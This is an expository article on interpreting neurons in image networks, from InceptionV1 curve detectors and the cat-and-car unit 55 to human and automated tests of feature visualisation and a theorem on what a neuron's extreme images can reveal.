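E has the same activation in every row, but that activation is evidence of a boundary for X, half of a stripe for Y, and evidence against the pattern for Z. An image optimised for E would show a clear edge but not these different roles.

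In InceptionV1, early curve detectors feed the larger curve detectors in mixed3b through 5 by 5 grids of weights. Olah and colleagues found that the positive weights in such a grid themselves form a curve. At each point along it, short curves that run in the same direction excite the larger detector, and short curves in the opposite orientation inhibit it. The same short curve therefore excites one larger detector and inhibits another.

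By mixed3a, the images are textures. Each neuron still covers only a small part of the input, so an image for the whole channel looks like a small pattern repeated. Researchers have nicknamed some of these channels, such as "pointillist" for mixed3a unit 139 and "brush strokes" for mixed3b unit 81, but these nicknames only describe how the images look. Closer study can reveal a simple rule behind an odd texture, as it did for the neurons that respond to fine detail beside a smooth area. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* counts fifteen of them in mixed3a. Olah and colleagues also saw this kind of neuron in AlexNet, VGG19 and a ResNet, so it is probably not an accident of one training run.

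### Curves, heads and cars

The next layer, mixed3b, has more than a dozen kinds of neuron in the same survey, including detectors for circles and for small heads. Its best-studied neurons, the curve detectors, respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. They prefer curves with a different colour on each side, and respond slightly more when short lines cross the curve at right angles. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) argues that these neurons are not polysemantic. Edges and angles also excite them weakly, but the paper treats this as a natural by-product of how the network detects curves. The researchers examined photographs at many levels of activation, not only the highest, and concluded that any second function would have to be rare. They also describe the family as covering every orientation, although later research found more curve detectors that exist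 only as combinations of neurons.

Later layers combine such shapes into parts and objects. InceptionV1 has to tell apart more than a hundred breeds of dog, and it has many neurons for dogs' heads. Olah and colleagues traced one group of them through several layers. Some neurons respond to heads that face left and others to heads that face right, and the two sets inhibit each other at each stage. Both sets finally feed into neurons that respond to a head facing either way. A neuron for a head with a neck responds only if the head is on the correct side of the neck, so the network does more than detect eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement.

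One neuron in layer mixed4c detects cars by combining the outputs of earlier neurons that detect windows in the upper part of its receptive field and wheels in the lower part. A person could describe it by this geometry or with the word "car", and either description would be roughly accurate.

Neurons in these later layers are easier to name, but the names are harder to check. An edge detector has an exact description that anyone can test with a few drawings, while "dog head" leaves open whether a wolf, a plush toy or a seal should count. The feature visualisation for a neuron that detects heads facing either direction shows parts of a dog in an arrangement that no real dog could have. Olah and colleagues still found it informative, and the photographs that activate the neuron supported their reading.

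### Several facets or several concepts

A late neuron often responds to things that look quite different. Olah and colleagues call any feature that responds to several distinct cases "multifaceted". The cases may be related, like dogs' heads facing left and right. The feature is polysemantic only if the cases are unrelated. A "pure" feature responds to one underlying property.

Three units in *Feature Visualization* show how a single optimised image can mislead in different ways. The channel that seemed to detect the tops of dogs' heads and turned out to respond to fur, spoon included, is mixed4a unit 143. It has one concept, and the first image made that concept look narrower than it is. (Its neighbour, unit 97, is similar: its images fall into four visibly different patterns, all of them curvy.)

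Unit 9 in mixed5a responds to balls. Images made with the diversity term show several kinds of ball, which share little in colour or surface pattern. People readily accept these as one idea because their language has the word "ball". The diversity term didn't separate the kinds cleanly. Ideally, one image would show a football and another a golf ball, but the method only rewards images for being different, so it may blend kinds that people keep apart.

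For mixed4e unit 55, the same technique produced two types of animal face, which the article labels cats and foxes, as well as car bodies. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert called this a strange mixture of ideas and took it as a sign that neurons may not be the right units for understanding a network.

The same procedure produced a set of differing images for the balls and for the cats and cars, and a person then decided whether the images in each set belonged together. We can't decide this from the weights either, because a neuron with positive inputs from "head facing left" and "head facing right" neurons has the same structure as one with positive inputs from "cat" and "car" neurons. We call the dog neuron multifaceted and the cat and car neuron polysemantic because of what we know about dogs and cars. If someone finds a property that cats and cars share and that the neuron follows, we will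 have to change its label even though the network is the same.

### Multimodal neurons in CLIP

The best-known neurons that seem to respond to an abstract idea come from CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with text. Goh, Olah and colleagues studied it using feature visualisation and top-activating examples in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021). One neuron responds to a photograph of a spider, an image of the word "spider", and the comic-book hero Spider-Man, whether in costume or as a drawing. OpenAI compares it with a cell in the human brain that fires for photographs and sketches of the actress Halle Berry and for her written name.

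A shared texture or outline couldn't explain these responses, since the word "spider" doesn't look like a spider. Goh and colleagues therefore made several images for each neuron, each steered towards one kind of content, such as faces, logos, buildings, nature or text. They found neurons for regions of the world, emotions, famous people and religious symbols, as well as three that appear to count, three for styles of art, and one for signs of digital alteration in an image. OpenAI reports that most of the neurons it examined in this version of CLIP were "readily interpretable" and describes them as extreme examples of multifaceted neurons. The people who made the images made this judgement themselves, without having to set a strict limit on how broad a single concept could be.

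Some neurons respond to more than their labels suggest. The "immigration" neuron, unit 395, also responds to Latin America. The "Middle East" neuron, unit 1895, has an association with terrorism. Unit 1257 fires both for dark-skinned people and for gorillas, a racist association that had already caused scandals in photo-tagging software. One could call these neurons polysemantic, because immigration and Latin America are different concepts, or say that each follows a single cluster of associations in the images and captions people put online. The same dispute exists over the brain cell that fired for both Mr. T and Dolph Lundgren. Either way, a one-word label such as "immigration" would leave out the behaviour that matters most to the model's users.

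Such unexpected responses can have consequences. CLIP's "finance" neuron, unit 1330, responds to both piggy banks and rows of dollar signs, and the researchers got CLIP to classify a dog as a piggy bank by making this neuron fire. Handwritten words in an ordinary photograph can fool the model in a similar way. Text in an image presumably excites other neurons too, so these errors are only weak evidence that this one neuron decides the label.

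A model may recognise a concept without having a single neuron for it. CLIP can often identify a photograph as San Francisco, and sometimes identify the neighbourhood, but researchers searched for a San Francisco neuron and found none. The concept also did not seem to be split between neurons for "California" and "city". The researchers suspect that the information is encoded as a direction or some more complicated pattern across many neurons.

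Cammarata, who also worked on *Zoom In*, noticed during the CLIP study that some neurons change their behaviour sharply between medium and strong activation. This matters for every claim about what a neuron detects, because top-activating examples and optimised images both show only strong activations and would miss whatever such a neuron does the rest of the time.

### Unit 55, from cats and cars to V shapes

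Unit 55 had become well known by 2020. In 2017 it was one strange example near the middle of a long article, described as responding to cats, foxes and cars. In 2020, *Zoom In* described it as responding to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and made the much firmer claim that it "isn't responding to some commonality of cars and cat faces". Olah and colleagues used the neuron to explain why polysemantic neurons were a major obstacle to their research.

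Popular introductions to the subject repeated the example. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* used it in 2023 to explain why one can't simply look for the "dog" neuron. An introductory article by AISafety.info argues against the idea that the neuron detects a property that cats and cars share. If it detected sleekness, for example, snakes and ferrets should excite it too. According to the article, researchers have run experiments of this kind on similar neurons and found that only cats and cars excite them.

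The reasoning is sound, but it can only rule out properties that somebody has thought of. If snakes don't activate the neuron, it does not detect sleekness, but it may detect some other property that cats and cars share. The feature visualisations have a similar weakness. Whiskers, furry legs and shiny metal in an optimised image help to raise the activation, but the neuron might still respond to the same outline without them.

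On 15 October 2026, Cammarata proposed that the images for unit 55 show a V shape, an idea nobody had tested. In the passage that thezvi quotes, he recalls that he had seen the grid of images hundreds of times before he spent a few seconds considering what single thing it might show. The face of a cat or a fox narrows from the ears to the chin, and the front of a car can form a similar outline.

He also reported images that would be unexpected under the old description, "cats and cars". Hindustan Times describes his version of the neuron as a detector of pointy objects that fires for pool tables but not for a Dobermann's face or a snail's shell. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* adds that V-shaped flames excite it, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect. If the neuron responds to flames and pool tables anywhere near as strongly as it does to cats, "cats and cars" is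 not a complete description of it.

Cammarata thinks unit 55 is typical. He says InceptionV1 has more than a hundred "generalized pose neurons", each of which detects one pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects, and that to his knowledge no one had noticed them before. Olah and colleagues reported superposition just after mixed4c, where the car signal spreads over neurons that mostly respond to dogs. If those neurons detect poses, the network may instead have sorted cars and dogs by pose.

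He advises trying to describe puzzling neurons without any groups of nouns. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes him saying he now thinks of a neuron as a kind of gate, and that the better question is "what a neuron lets through and what it keeps out". He attributes most of the remaining oddities to recursive generalisation, in which a neuron grows related offshoots during training.

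"Pointy" and "V-shaped" are vague, so it is hard to predict from either word which images will excite the neuron. Many people would have guessed a Dobermann's face, with its narrow muzzle and often pointed ears, but few would have guessed a pool table. A V-shape account also has to explain the cat legs in the 2020 description. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and IBTimes UK reports that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and Goodfire had not yet published the technical paper meant to accompany it.

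### What a blind test would have to show

Cat faces and V-shaped outlines usually come together, so most of the images that excite unit 55 fit both accounts equally well. To separate them, one has to vary the shape and the object independently:

| Kind of image | Prediction if it detects V shapes | Prediction if it detects cats, foxes and cars | Examples in the press accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, fox or car, with a V shape | High | High | Faces of cats and foxes, fronts of cars |
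| Cat, fox or car, without a V shape | Low | High | None |
| Something else, with a V shape | High | Low | Flames, pool tables |
| Something else, without a V shape | Low | Low | Dobermann's face, snail's shell |

The Dobermann and the snail don't help decide between the V shape and the older description, because both predict a low activation for them. Only the flames and pool tables favour the V shape. The two press reports give no example from the second row, such as a cat curled up asleep or a small car with a round front, and those images could provide the strongest evidence against Cammarata's account.

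Suppose testers collected 100 images for each of the two middle rows. If the neuron fired for 10 of the cats and cars without a V and 90 of the other V shapes, Cammarata would be right. If it fired for 90 of the cats and cars and 10 of the other V shapes, the old description would stand. If it fired for 90 of each, either property alone would be enough, and the neuron would be polysemantic, with V shapes as one of its concepts. If it fired for 10 of each, it would need both properties together.

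Such a test is convincing only if the testers can't adjust it along the way. They would have to write down what counts as a V shape and as firing before seeing any results. People who don't know the activations would then choose and sort the images. The images would have to be new, since a description based on a set of pictures will naturally fit those pictures. They should also cover the whole range of activations, in case the neuron behaves differently at medium strength. A public viewer of InceptionV1, with pages such as *conv2d0 · Channel 0*, shows an optimised image for a neuron and the ten photographs that activate it most. These are useful for forming a guess about what the neuron detects, but ten extreme examples are too few to test that guess.

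A tester could draw a sharp V and gradually open the angle or round off the tip, then repeat the series with fur, metal and plain lines. If unit 55 detects the V shape, its activation should fall steadily whatever the surface. If plain lines had no effect, that would be weaker evidence against Cammarata, because a neuron this late in the network might respond to a shape only when it appears on something that looks solid. A tester could also check the weights. If unit 55 gets most of its input from neurons for slanted edges and tapering outlines, that would support the V shape, whereas separate inputs from cat neurons and car neurons would support the older view.

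The test also needs a baseline, because people are good at finding something in common between unrelated things. *The Beauty of Something Grown* uses an imagined neuron that fires for red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit and ceramic tiles, all of which Italy makes, to show that a seemingly random set can have a hidden theme. But a clever reader could probably find a link between four items drawn at random, too. So the person who describes unit 55 should also see groups that mix images from several neurons, without knowing which groups are mixed. If that person finds an equally convincing theme for the mixed groups, the theme for unit 55 is little evidence of what the unit responds to.

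Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, introduce an automatic index that is high when a neuron's top images fall into groups with different meanings. The index multiplies three scores, each calibrated against chance: how clearly the images form clusters, how well the clusters match labelled categories, and how much the clusters differ in meaning, as measured by CLIP. One low score therefore pulls the index down. For example, hypothetical scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 would give an index of 0.072.

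This guards against seeing separate groups where there are none, but it can't be used to decide between the two accounts of unit 55. Cats and cars form clear clusters, match separate labels and mean different things, so the neuron would probably score high even if it responded only to V shapes. The index measures whether the objects in the images are of different kinds. Cammarata agrees that they are, but claims the neuron responds to something else about them.

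### What hand-picked cases can establish

Studying a single neuron closely can prove that something exists or refute a claim about all neurons. The curve detectors are strong evidence that a network can develop neurons with one describable function. The fur neuron proves that a clear image can suggest the wrong concept. If the V-shape account of unit 55 holds up in a fair test, it will refute the claim that cats and cars share nothing the neuron could be responding to. It will also cast doubt on similar inspections that led researchers to call other neurons polysemantic, since the people who made this mistake knew the network better than almost anyone.

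Such cases can't show how common each kind of neuron is, however many there are, because researchers chose them for being clear, strange or memorable. If 8 of the 800 channels in one layer were hopeless mixtures, and 720 of the 800 in another, someone looking for a striking example would find one in either layer, and readers would see the same picture of a cat next to a car. Cammarata's argument has the same limit when it rests on unit 55. Reclassifying the most famous polysemantic neuron doesn't show whether the other channels in its layer are polysemantic, and even his count of more than a hundred pose neurons depends on his own judgement of what counts as a pose. His percentages for language models come from different networks and need separate evidence. To estimate how many neurons people can really understand, researchers have to pick neurons at random and show the images to people who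 have no stake in the answer.

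## Whether people can predict a neuron from its images

If a set of images explains a neuron, people who have studied the images should be able to predict how the neuron will respond to a new photograph. Researchers in Tübingen, Germany, built an experiment on this idea. One side of a screen shows nine reference images that activate a neuron strongly, and the other shows nine that activate it as little as possible. Two new photographs appear in the middle, one from each end of the neuron's range, and the participant picks the one that should activate it more. Participants don't have to describe what the neuron detects, or even know what a neuron is. The researchers told lay participants that the images were the favourites and non-favourites of a computer program.

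Guessing gives the right answer half the time. If participants guess whenever they don't know the answer, a score of 82 per cent means that they knew it in 64 per cent of the trials and guessed correctly in half of the other 36 per cent. A score of 60 per cent means that they knew it in only 20 per cent of the trials.

A high score shows that the reference images contain enough information to tell the neuron's extremes apart, but people can score well without finding the right description. Suppose a neuron detects dogs' snouts, and the two new photographs show a spaniel and a bridge. People who think the neuron detects snouts, dogs, fur or animals in general will all pick the spaniel.

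### Optimised images against photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues ran this experiment on InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). In some trials, the reference images were made with the 2017 feature visualisation method. In others, they were the photographs that activate the neuron most and least, which the researchers had intended as a simple baseline.

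Ten people who knew convolutional networks took part in the first experiment, which covered 45 neurons (whole channels, averaged over all positions). The researchers drew 36 of these at random and picked the other nine because their images looked clear. The second experiment had 23 participants, including 13 lay people, and covered 80 randomly drawn neurons. It also varied how many reference images people saw.

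| Reference images | First experiment, nine high and nine low | Second experiment, nine high and nine low | Second experiment, one high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised images | 82% | 72% | about 65% |
| Photographs | 92% | 91% | 73% |
| None | close to 50% | not tested | not tested |

Optimised images clearly help, but photographs help more. Among correct answers, people also responded about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Experts did no better than lay people. People scored only slightly higher on the hand-picked neurons than on the random ones, and the difference was not significant. This gives some reassurance that published examples are not wildly unrepresentative, although nine neurons are too few to reveal a modest difference.

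Photographs may have an unfair advantage as references because the test images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to know how a network behaves on natural images. That is reasonable, but people can match photographs by a shared background without knowing what causes the activation. The test photographs also produced extreme activations. In trials with nine references, the strongly activating test photograph came from roughly the top 0.2 per cent of 50,000 photographs.

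### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

Optimised images are supposed to be good at distinguishing what causes a neuron to activate from what usually appears alongside the cause. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activates a neuron and made two copies, each partly covered by a square of 90 by 90 pixels. In one copy, they put the square where it lowered the activation most, and in the other, where it lowered it least. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the neuron more. If a neuron responds to a dog's head, anyone who has understood this should pick the copy in which the head is still visible.

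The study recruited 323 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, and its main comparison used 50 people in each of five conditions. People who saw optimised images as references chose correctly in about 67 per cent of trials. Those who saw photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch were correct in 66 to 67 per cent. People who saw no reference images were correct in 60 per cent, and only this condition differed significantly from the rest.

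They could do this because some parts of a photograph usually matter more than others. Two simple rules that use no information about the neuron each score 63 per cent. One picks the copy with the main object least hidden, and the other picks the copy where the square hides the more uniform area.

The two lead authors, who had designed the task, scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the online workers, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores. But the highest achievable score is unclear, because a square of fixed size can cover too much or too little of whatever affects the activation, and in some photographs the two squares had similar effects. People tended to do better when the effects differed more. They also did well on a few neurons, including one that seemed to respond to something yellow and black, but scored at or just above chance on most.

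The same study repeated the original two-photograph task online with some of the original neurons and again found photographs more helpful than optimised images. This advantage disappeared only when people had to judge which part of a picture matters, so some of it may come from matching the overall look of pictures. Optimised images were supposed to be suited to judging which part matters, but they did no better than photographs there.

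### Larger and newer networks

InceptionV1 dates from 2014, so its neurons might be harder to read than those of better networks. There were two reasons to expect neurons to become easier to read as networks and their training datasets grew. Networks trained on more data make decisions that agree more closely with human ones, which might mean that they rely on features people also use. A larger network also has more neurons, so it should have less need to store several features in one neuron.

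Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this on nine networks. The smallest was InceptionV1, with 6.8 million adjustable numbers, and the largest was ConvNeXt-B, a much newer convolutional network with 89 million. The others were an ordinary ResNet-50, a wider version of it, a version trained to resist adversarial examples, DenseNet-201, a vision transformer, and two networks trained like CLIP on 400 million captioned images. Most of the seven networks not trained like CLIP learned from ImageNet, which has about a million labelled photographs.

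The researchers picked 84 neurons from each network by choosing a random layer and then a random neuron within it, and had about 30 people judge each neuron. With only 30 answers, a neuron could easily score 60 per cent by guessing. They collected over 130,000 answers from more than 1,900 people, and 76,000 passed their quality checks.

With photographs as references, people scored about 80 per cent on every network. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and people did slightly worse on ConvNeXt-B and the vision transformer. Most of the differences between networks were not significant. The researchers tested enough neurons to detect differences of about ten percentage points, so they could have missed smaller effects of network size. The result does rule out neurons becoming much clearer as networks grow. It is less decisive about superposition, because a larger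 network may also learn more features and still not have enough neurons for them.

Feature visualisations were less helpful than photographs in every network where the researchers tried both. They left the vision transformers out of this comparison because they knew of no visualisation method they could justify using on those networks. People did significantly better with visualisations from the ResNet trained to resist adversarial examples than with those from the ordinary ResNet, presumably because such training leaves fewer ways to raise an activation with meaningless patterns. Photographs were still far more helpful for the adversarially trained network.

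For almost all the networks, people shown photographs were right more often when they rated themselves as confident, but with optimised images this held for at most two networks. So people who misread an optimised image usually couldn't tell from their confidence that they were wrong.

The comparison isn't quite fair to the newer networks, because researchers developed the 2017 recipe on InceptionV1. Zimmermann and colleagues found that its settings did not carry over to the newer networks, sometimes not even between neurons in the same layer. So they searched for the right settings for each neuron and made sure that every set of images activated it at least as strongly as any photograph did. But they kept the basic method, and none of these experiments used MACO or VITAL. VITAL might do better, since it builds its images to resemble the patches that activate the neuron most.

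### When the test photographs are less extreme

A score of 80 per cent comes from the easiest version of the task, which uses test photographs from the ends of a neuron's activation range. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment on ResNet-50 and its CLIP counterpart with less extreme test photographs. They took the high-activation photographs from the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles, and chose correspondingly less extreme low-activation ones. The reference images stayed as extreme as before.

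Scores fell sharply at the first increase in difficulty, and with optimised images they dropped close to the level of guessing. The researchers did not test optimised images on the harder versions because scores had already been fairly low on the easiest version. With photographs, scores kept falling at each step. The neurons that people found easy at first were not reliably the ones they still understood on later versions.

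The first step, "medium" difficulty, is closer to the extreme than its name suggests. A photograph at the 99th percentile activates a neuron more strongly than 99 in 100 others do, although in a collection of a million, 10,000 activate it more strongly still. Even on such photographs, people who had seen the images that activate the neuron most strongly could not predict its response well. This fits the 2021 study's mathematical point that knowing where a function is highest doesn't tell you its values elsewhere.

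The harder task might be unfair if a neuron behaves differently at its highest activations than just below them. The researchers found that the distribution of activations has a single, smoothly tapering hump rather than separate peaks, so they think the neuron behaves the same way for the harder photographs. But a mixture of behaviours can also produce a smooth distribution. If cats produce activations between 5 and 9 and cars produce activations between 3 and 7, the two groups overlap and can form one hump. The nine reference images with the highest activations might then show only cats, while many of the harder test photographs show cars. People would fail, which would be a sign that the top images were misleading about the neuron.

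### Replacing the participants with a program

Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of InceptionV1's roughly 7,000 neurons this way would take more than 200,000 answers and cost around $25,000. They also tried to predict how well people would do from the activations alone, but neither how concentrated a neuron's response is within the image nor how rarely it fires was predictive.

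Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program that compares pictures. The program uses DreamSim, a model trained to agree with people about how similar two images look. It works out how similar each test photograph is, on average, to the high references E⁺ and to the low references E⁻. If s stands for this average similarity, q⁺ for the high test photograph and q⁻ for the low one, the probability of a correct choice is

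p = σ(α · {[s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)] − [s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)]})

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability, and α sets how confident the program is. The machine interpretability score of a neuron is the average of p over 20 such tasks. Here is one task with invented similarities:

| Test photograph | Similarity to high references | Similarity to low references | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
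| High (q⁺) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Low (q⁻) | 0.35 | 0.45 | −0.10 |

The difference between the two rows is 0.30 − (−0.10) = 0.40. The paper gives α as 0.16, which is presumably a divisor. DreamSim's similarities can't exceed 1, so multiplying by 0.16 could never give a probability above 0.66, far below the scores the paper reports. Dividing gives 0.40/0.16 = 2.5, so p is about 0.92.

Across the neurons of the 2023 study, the program's scores and the human ones have a correlation of 0.80. A correlation of 1 would be perfect agreement, but noise in the human answers limits any method to about 0.82. Zimmermann and colleagues then tested the program on neurons that no one had judged. They took the 42 neurons with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest from both InceptionV1 and ResNet-50, and recruited 236 new participants. People did best on the highest-scoring neurons and worst on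 the lowest-scoring ones, with randomly chosen neurons in between.

Using a program instead of human participants, the researchers could score more than 70 million neurons in 835 image networks. Network averages ran from about 0.80 to 0.91, with InceptionV1 the highest. Much of what researchers in the field believe about feature visualisation comes from studying this one network, so they may overestimate how predictable neurons are in general. The networks differed mostly in their lowest-scoring neurons. Some had a separate group that scored only slightly above 0.5, so the top images for those neurons gave the program almost no useful information.

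Networks that classify ImageNet photographs more accurately tended to score lower, with a correlation between −0.5 and −0.6. The 2023 study had found no such relation with photographs as references, but it tested only nine networks, too few to show one of this strength reliably. A single ResNet-50 showed the same pattern during training. Its average score jumped to about 0.93 after the first pass through the training images, then declined while its accuracy kept rising. The researchers suspect that the network first learns simple detectors, such as colour detectors, and later replaces them with more complicated ones. If so, the score would fall because the neurons detect things that are harder to see, not because they mix unrelated concepts.

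Neurons in wider layers scored higher, which fits the idea that crowding forces neurons to share features. The reported correlation for convolutional and linear layers is 0.94, but it comes from only five points, each an average over many layers. Averaging removes most of the scatter, so the correlation is weak evidence of how well width predicts the score of any particular layer. Wider layers also tend to differ in other ways, such as their depth in the network.

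### High scores without a single concept

The ResNet-50 scored above chance before training, when its weights were still random. Many of its neurons responded strongly to colour. If a random neuron's top photographs are mostly blue and its bottom ones mostly orange, a person or a program can answer correctly by picking the bluer test photograph. Blue is a concept people can name, but Borowski and colleagues report that their hardest neurons seemed to have features that match no human concept. They also report that they were often surprised when people found the right answer, for reasons the researchers couldn't identify.

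People can also succeed by recognising the low photograph instead of the high one, and three of Borowski's participants said the low references were important to their choices. Those references can show something that has no effect on the rest of the network, because Borowski and colleagues measured each activation before the ReLU sets negative values to 0. If a neuron gives −8 for a striped wall and −1 for an empty sky, later layers receive 0 in both cases, yet a participant who had noticed the stripes would get credit for understanding the neuron.

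A polysemantic neuron can score as well as a monosemantic one. Suppose the nine high references for unit 55 of InceptionV1's layer mixed4e show four cats, three foxes and two cars, and the test photographs show a car and a bowl of soup. Anyone would pick the car, whether they think the neuron detects V shapes or a mixture of animals and vehicles. The program would do worse than a person, because it averages the similarity over all nine references and only two of them look like a car, but it would probably still pick the car. A low score doesn't show that a neuron is polysemantic either, because the neuron may respond to a single subtle texture that nobody notices.

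For these reasons, neither version of the task can measure how many neurons have a single concept. Zimmermann and colleagues also warn against training networks to raise the automated score, since a network could score very well and still be hard for people to understand. One could adapt the task to the dispute over unit 55 by giving each participant one of the two descriptions instead of reference images, then asking which of two photographs activates the neuron more. The pairs should be ones on which the descriptions disagree. The better description is the one whose readers choose correctly more often.

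## Whether the images reflect how the network handles real photographs

People learned something from optimised images in these experiments, but less than from photographs. One possible reason is that the network processes the two differently. A photograph of a tabby cat presumably excites the "tabby cat" neuron through earlier neurons for fur, ears and whiskers. An optimised image might do the same, or it might excite the neuron strongly through combinations of patterns that no photograph contains. In that case, the image would show one way to excite the neuron, but not how the network recognises tabby cats.

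In *Don't trust your eyes* (2024), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, several of whom ran the Tübingen experiments, looked for such a difference inside InceptionV1. They also proved a theorem about how little the extremes of a function reveal about the rest of it.

### Comparing activations layer by layer

The check uses neurons in the last layer, because each of them stands for a label and everyone knows what it should respond to. For one label, it has these steps:

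1. Make an optimised image for the label's neuron with the 2017 method.
2. Run the image through the network and record the activations in every layer.
3. Do the same with photographs of that label and photographs of other labels.
4. In each layer, measure how similar the optimised image's activations are to those of photographs of its own label.
5. In the same layer, measure how similar two photographs of the same label are, and how similar two photographs of different labels are.
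6. Put the optimised image on a scale between these two baselines:

score = (s_image − s_different) / (s_same − s_different)

The score is 1 if the optimised image resembles photographs of its label as much as they resemble one another, and 0 if it resembles them only as much as photographs with different labels do. If the similarities in some layer were 0.50 for photographs with the same label, 0.30 for photographs with different labels and 0.35 for the optimised image, the score would be (0.35 − 0.30)/(0.50 − 0.30), or 0.25.

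Similarity is measured with Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks all the activations in a layer from lowest to highest for each picture and measures how well two pictures' rankings agree. The largest layer of InceptionV1 has 802,816 activations per picture, and Geirhos and colleagues estimated that comparing photographs of all 1,000 labels would take about 1,800 years. They therefore drew ten labels at random, made ten optimised images for each, and compared only a sample of the possible pairs. They left out photographs that the network had labelled wrongly.

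The score stayed near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers. In those layers, an optimised image of a cat was no closer to photographs of cats than photographs of flowers or pizzas were. The score rose in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

The late rise is only mildly reassuring. The optimisation forces the label neuron to a high activation, which is hard to do without activating the layers just before it in roughly the right way. Geirhos and colleagues point out that similar activations in late layers can still arise by different routes. They accept that an optimised image may differ from a photograph in its edges and colours. But the network should at least process the two similarly in the middle and later layers, where researchers believe neurons respond to parts of objects, and in many middle layers it did not.

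### What a low score means

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. Their measurements support the weaker claim that the network handles these images very differently from photographs, which doesn't necessarily mean that the images misrepresent what neurons respond to in photographs.

Photographs of any subject share features such as smooth areas, shadows and a limited range of colours, and an optimised image lacks many of these features. Suppose that its odd colours and repeated patterns lower its similarity to cat photographs by 0.15, while its fur and ears raise it by 0.15. With a baseline of 0.30 for different labels, the image ends up at 0.30 and scores 0, although the network detected cat features in it. The rank correlation gives every activation in the layer equal weight, so it can't separate the two effects.

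An anonymous reviewer asked whether the images fail simply because they are unlike anything in the training data. The researchers recalculated the baselines with photographs from ImageNet-V2, which has the same labels as the original dataset but is harder for most networks, and from NINCO, which contains only things that have no ImageNet label. Except in the last few layers, two NINCO photographs of the same kind of thing were still far more alike than an optimised image and a photograph of its label. So unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the result. But both sets consist of photographs, and the researchers acknowledge that optimised images may be further from the training data than NINCO is.

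Layout may also affect the score, because the check compares activations at the same positions and photographs of one label often share a composition, with the object in the middle and the ground below. An image that repeats a cat's face across the frame would lose some similarity for that reason alone. The scale also magnifies small errors in layers where photographs of the same label are barely more alike than photographs of different labels. If the baselines were 0.12 and 0.10, an error of 0.01 in the optimised image's similarity would move its score by 0.5. To limit this problem, the researchers dropped the few layers in which the baselines differed by less than 0.01 and averaged the scores over seven neighbouring layers.

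Even with a high score, an image can mislead readers about what a neuron detects. If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, a neuron might respond only to the grass. A realistic optimised image of a cow on grass would then pass the check, but it could lead readers to think the neuron detects cows.

### Why the extremes of a function say little about the rest

An ideal feature visualisation gives the image that activates a neuron most, and one can make a second image that activates it least. Geirhos and colleagues asked whether these two images, together with their activations, let anyone predict the neuron's activation for a new image. Under their theorem they don't, just as knowing the position and height of a country's highest and lowest points doesn't tell you the height of its capital.

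Take a network whose only input is the brightness x of one pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white. Neuron F computes ReLU(2x − 1), and neuron G computes 1 − ReLU(1 − 2x):

| Brightness | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| G | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

White gives both neurons their highest activation, 1, and black gives both their lowest, 0. Somebody who knows only this can't tell F from G. For mid-grey, the right answer is 0 for one neuron and 1 for the other, so a guess of 0.5 is wrong by 0.5 either way, and any other guess is worse for one of them. (G also reaches 1 at every brightness above 0.5, and F stays at 0 below it. If we tilted these flat stretches very slightly, each extreme would be unique and the rest would barely change.)

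In the general version, an image is a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, and a neuron is a function f from images to activations, also between 0 and 1. Feature visualisation supplies four things:

Φ(f) = (x_min, x_max, f_min, f_max)

These are the images with the lowest and highest activation, and the two activations. A decoder D is any rule that turns Φ(f) into a prediction for every image. The laziest decoder always predicts the midpoint of f_min and f_max, and it is never wrong by more than half the range. According to the theorem, no decoder can guarantee anything better. For every f in certain classes of functions, and for every D, the same class contains a function f′ with Φ(f′) = Φ(f) and

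max over x of |f′(x) − D(Φ(f′))(x)| ≥ (f′_max − f′_min) / 2

The proof uses pairs like F and G. A second theorem gives the same negative answer to an easier question, whether the activation for a new image is closer to the maximum or to the minimum. The answers depend on what one already knows about the function:

| What is known about the function | Can the extremes predict its values? | Can they show which extreme a value is nearer to? |
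|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network, trained or untrained | No | No |
| It consists of straight pieces | No | No |
| It only rises or only falls | No | No |
| It is convex (it never bends downwards) | No | No |
| It never changes faster than a known rate L | No | Only if L is small |
| It is a weighted sum of two or more inputs, plus a constant | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of one input, plus a constant | Yes | Yes |
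| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

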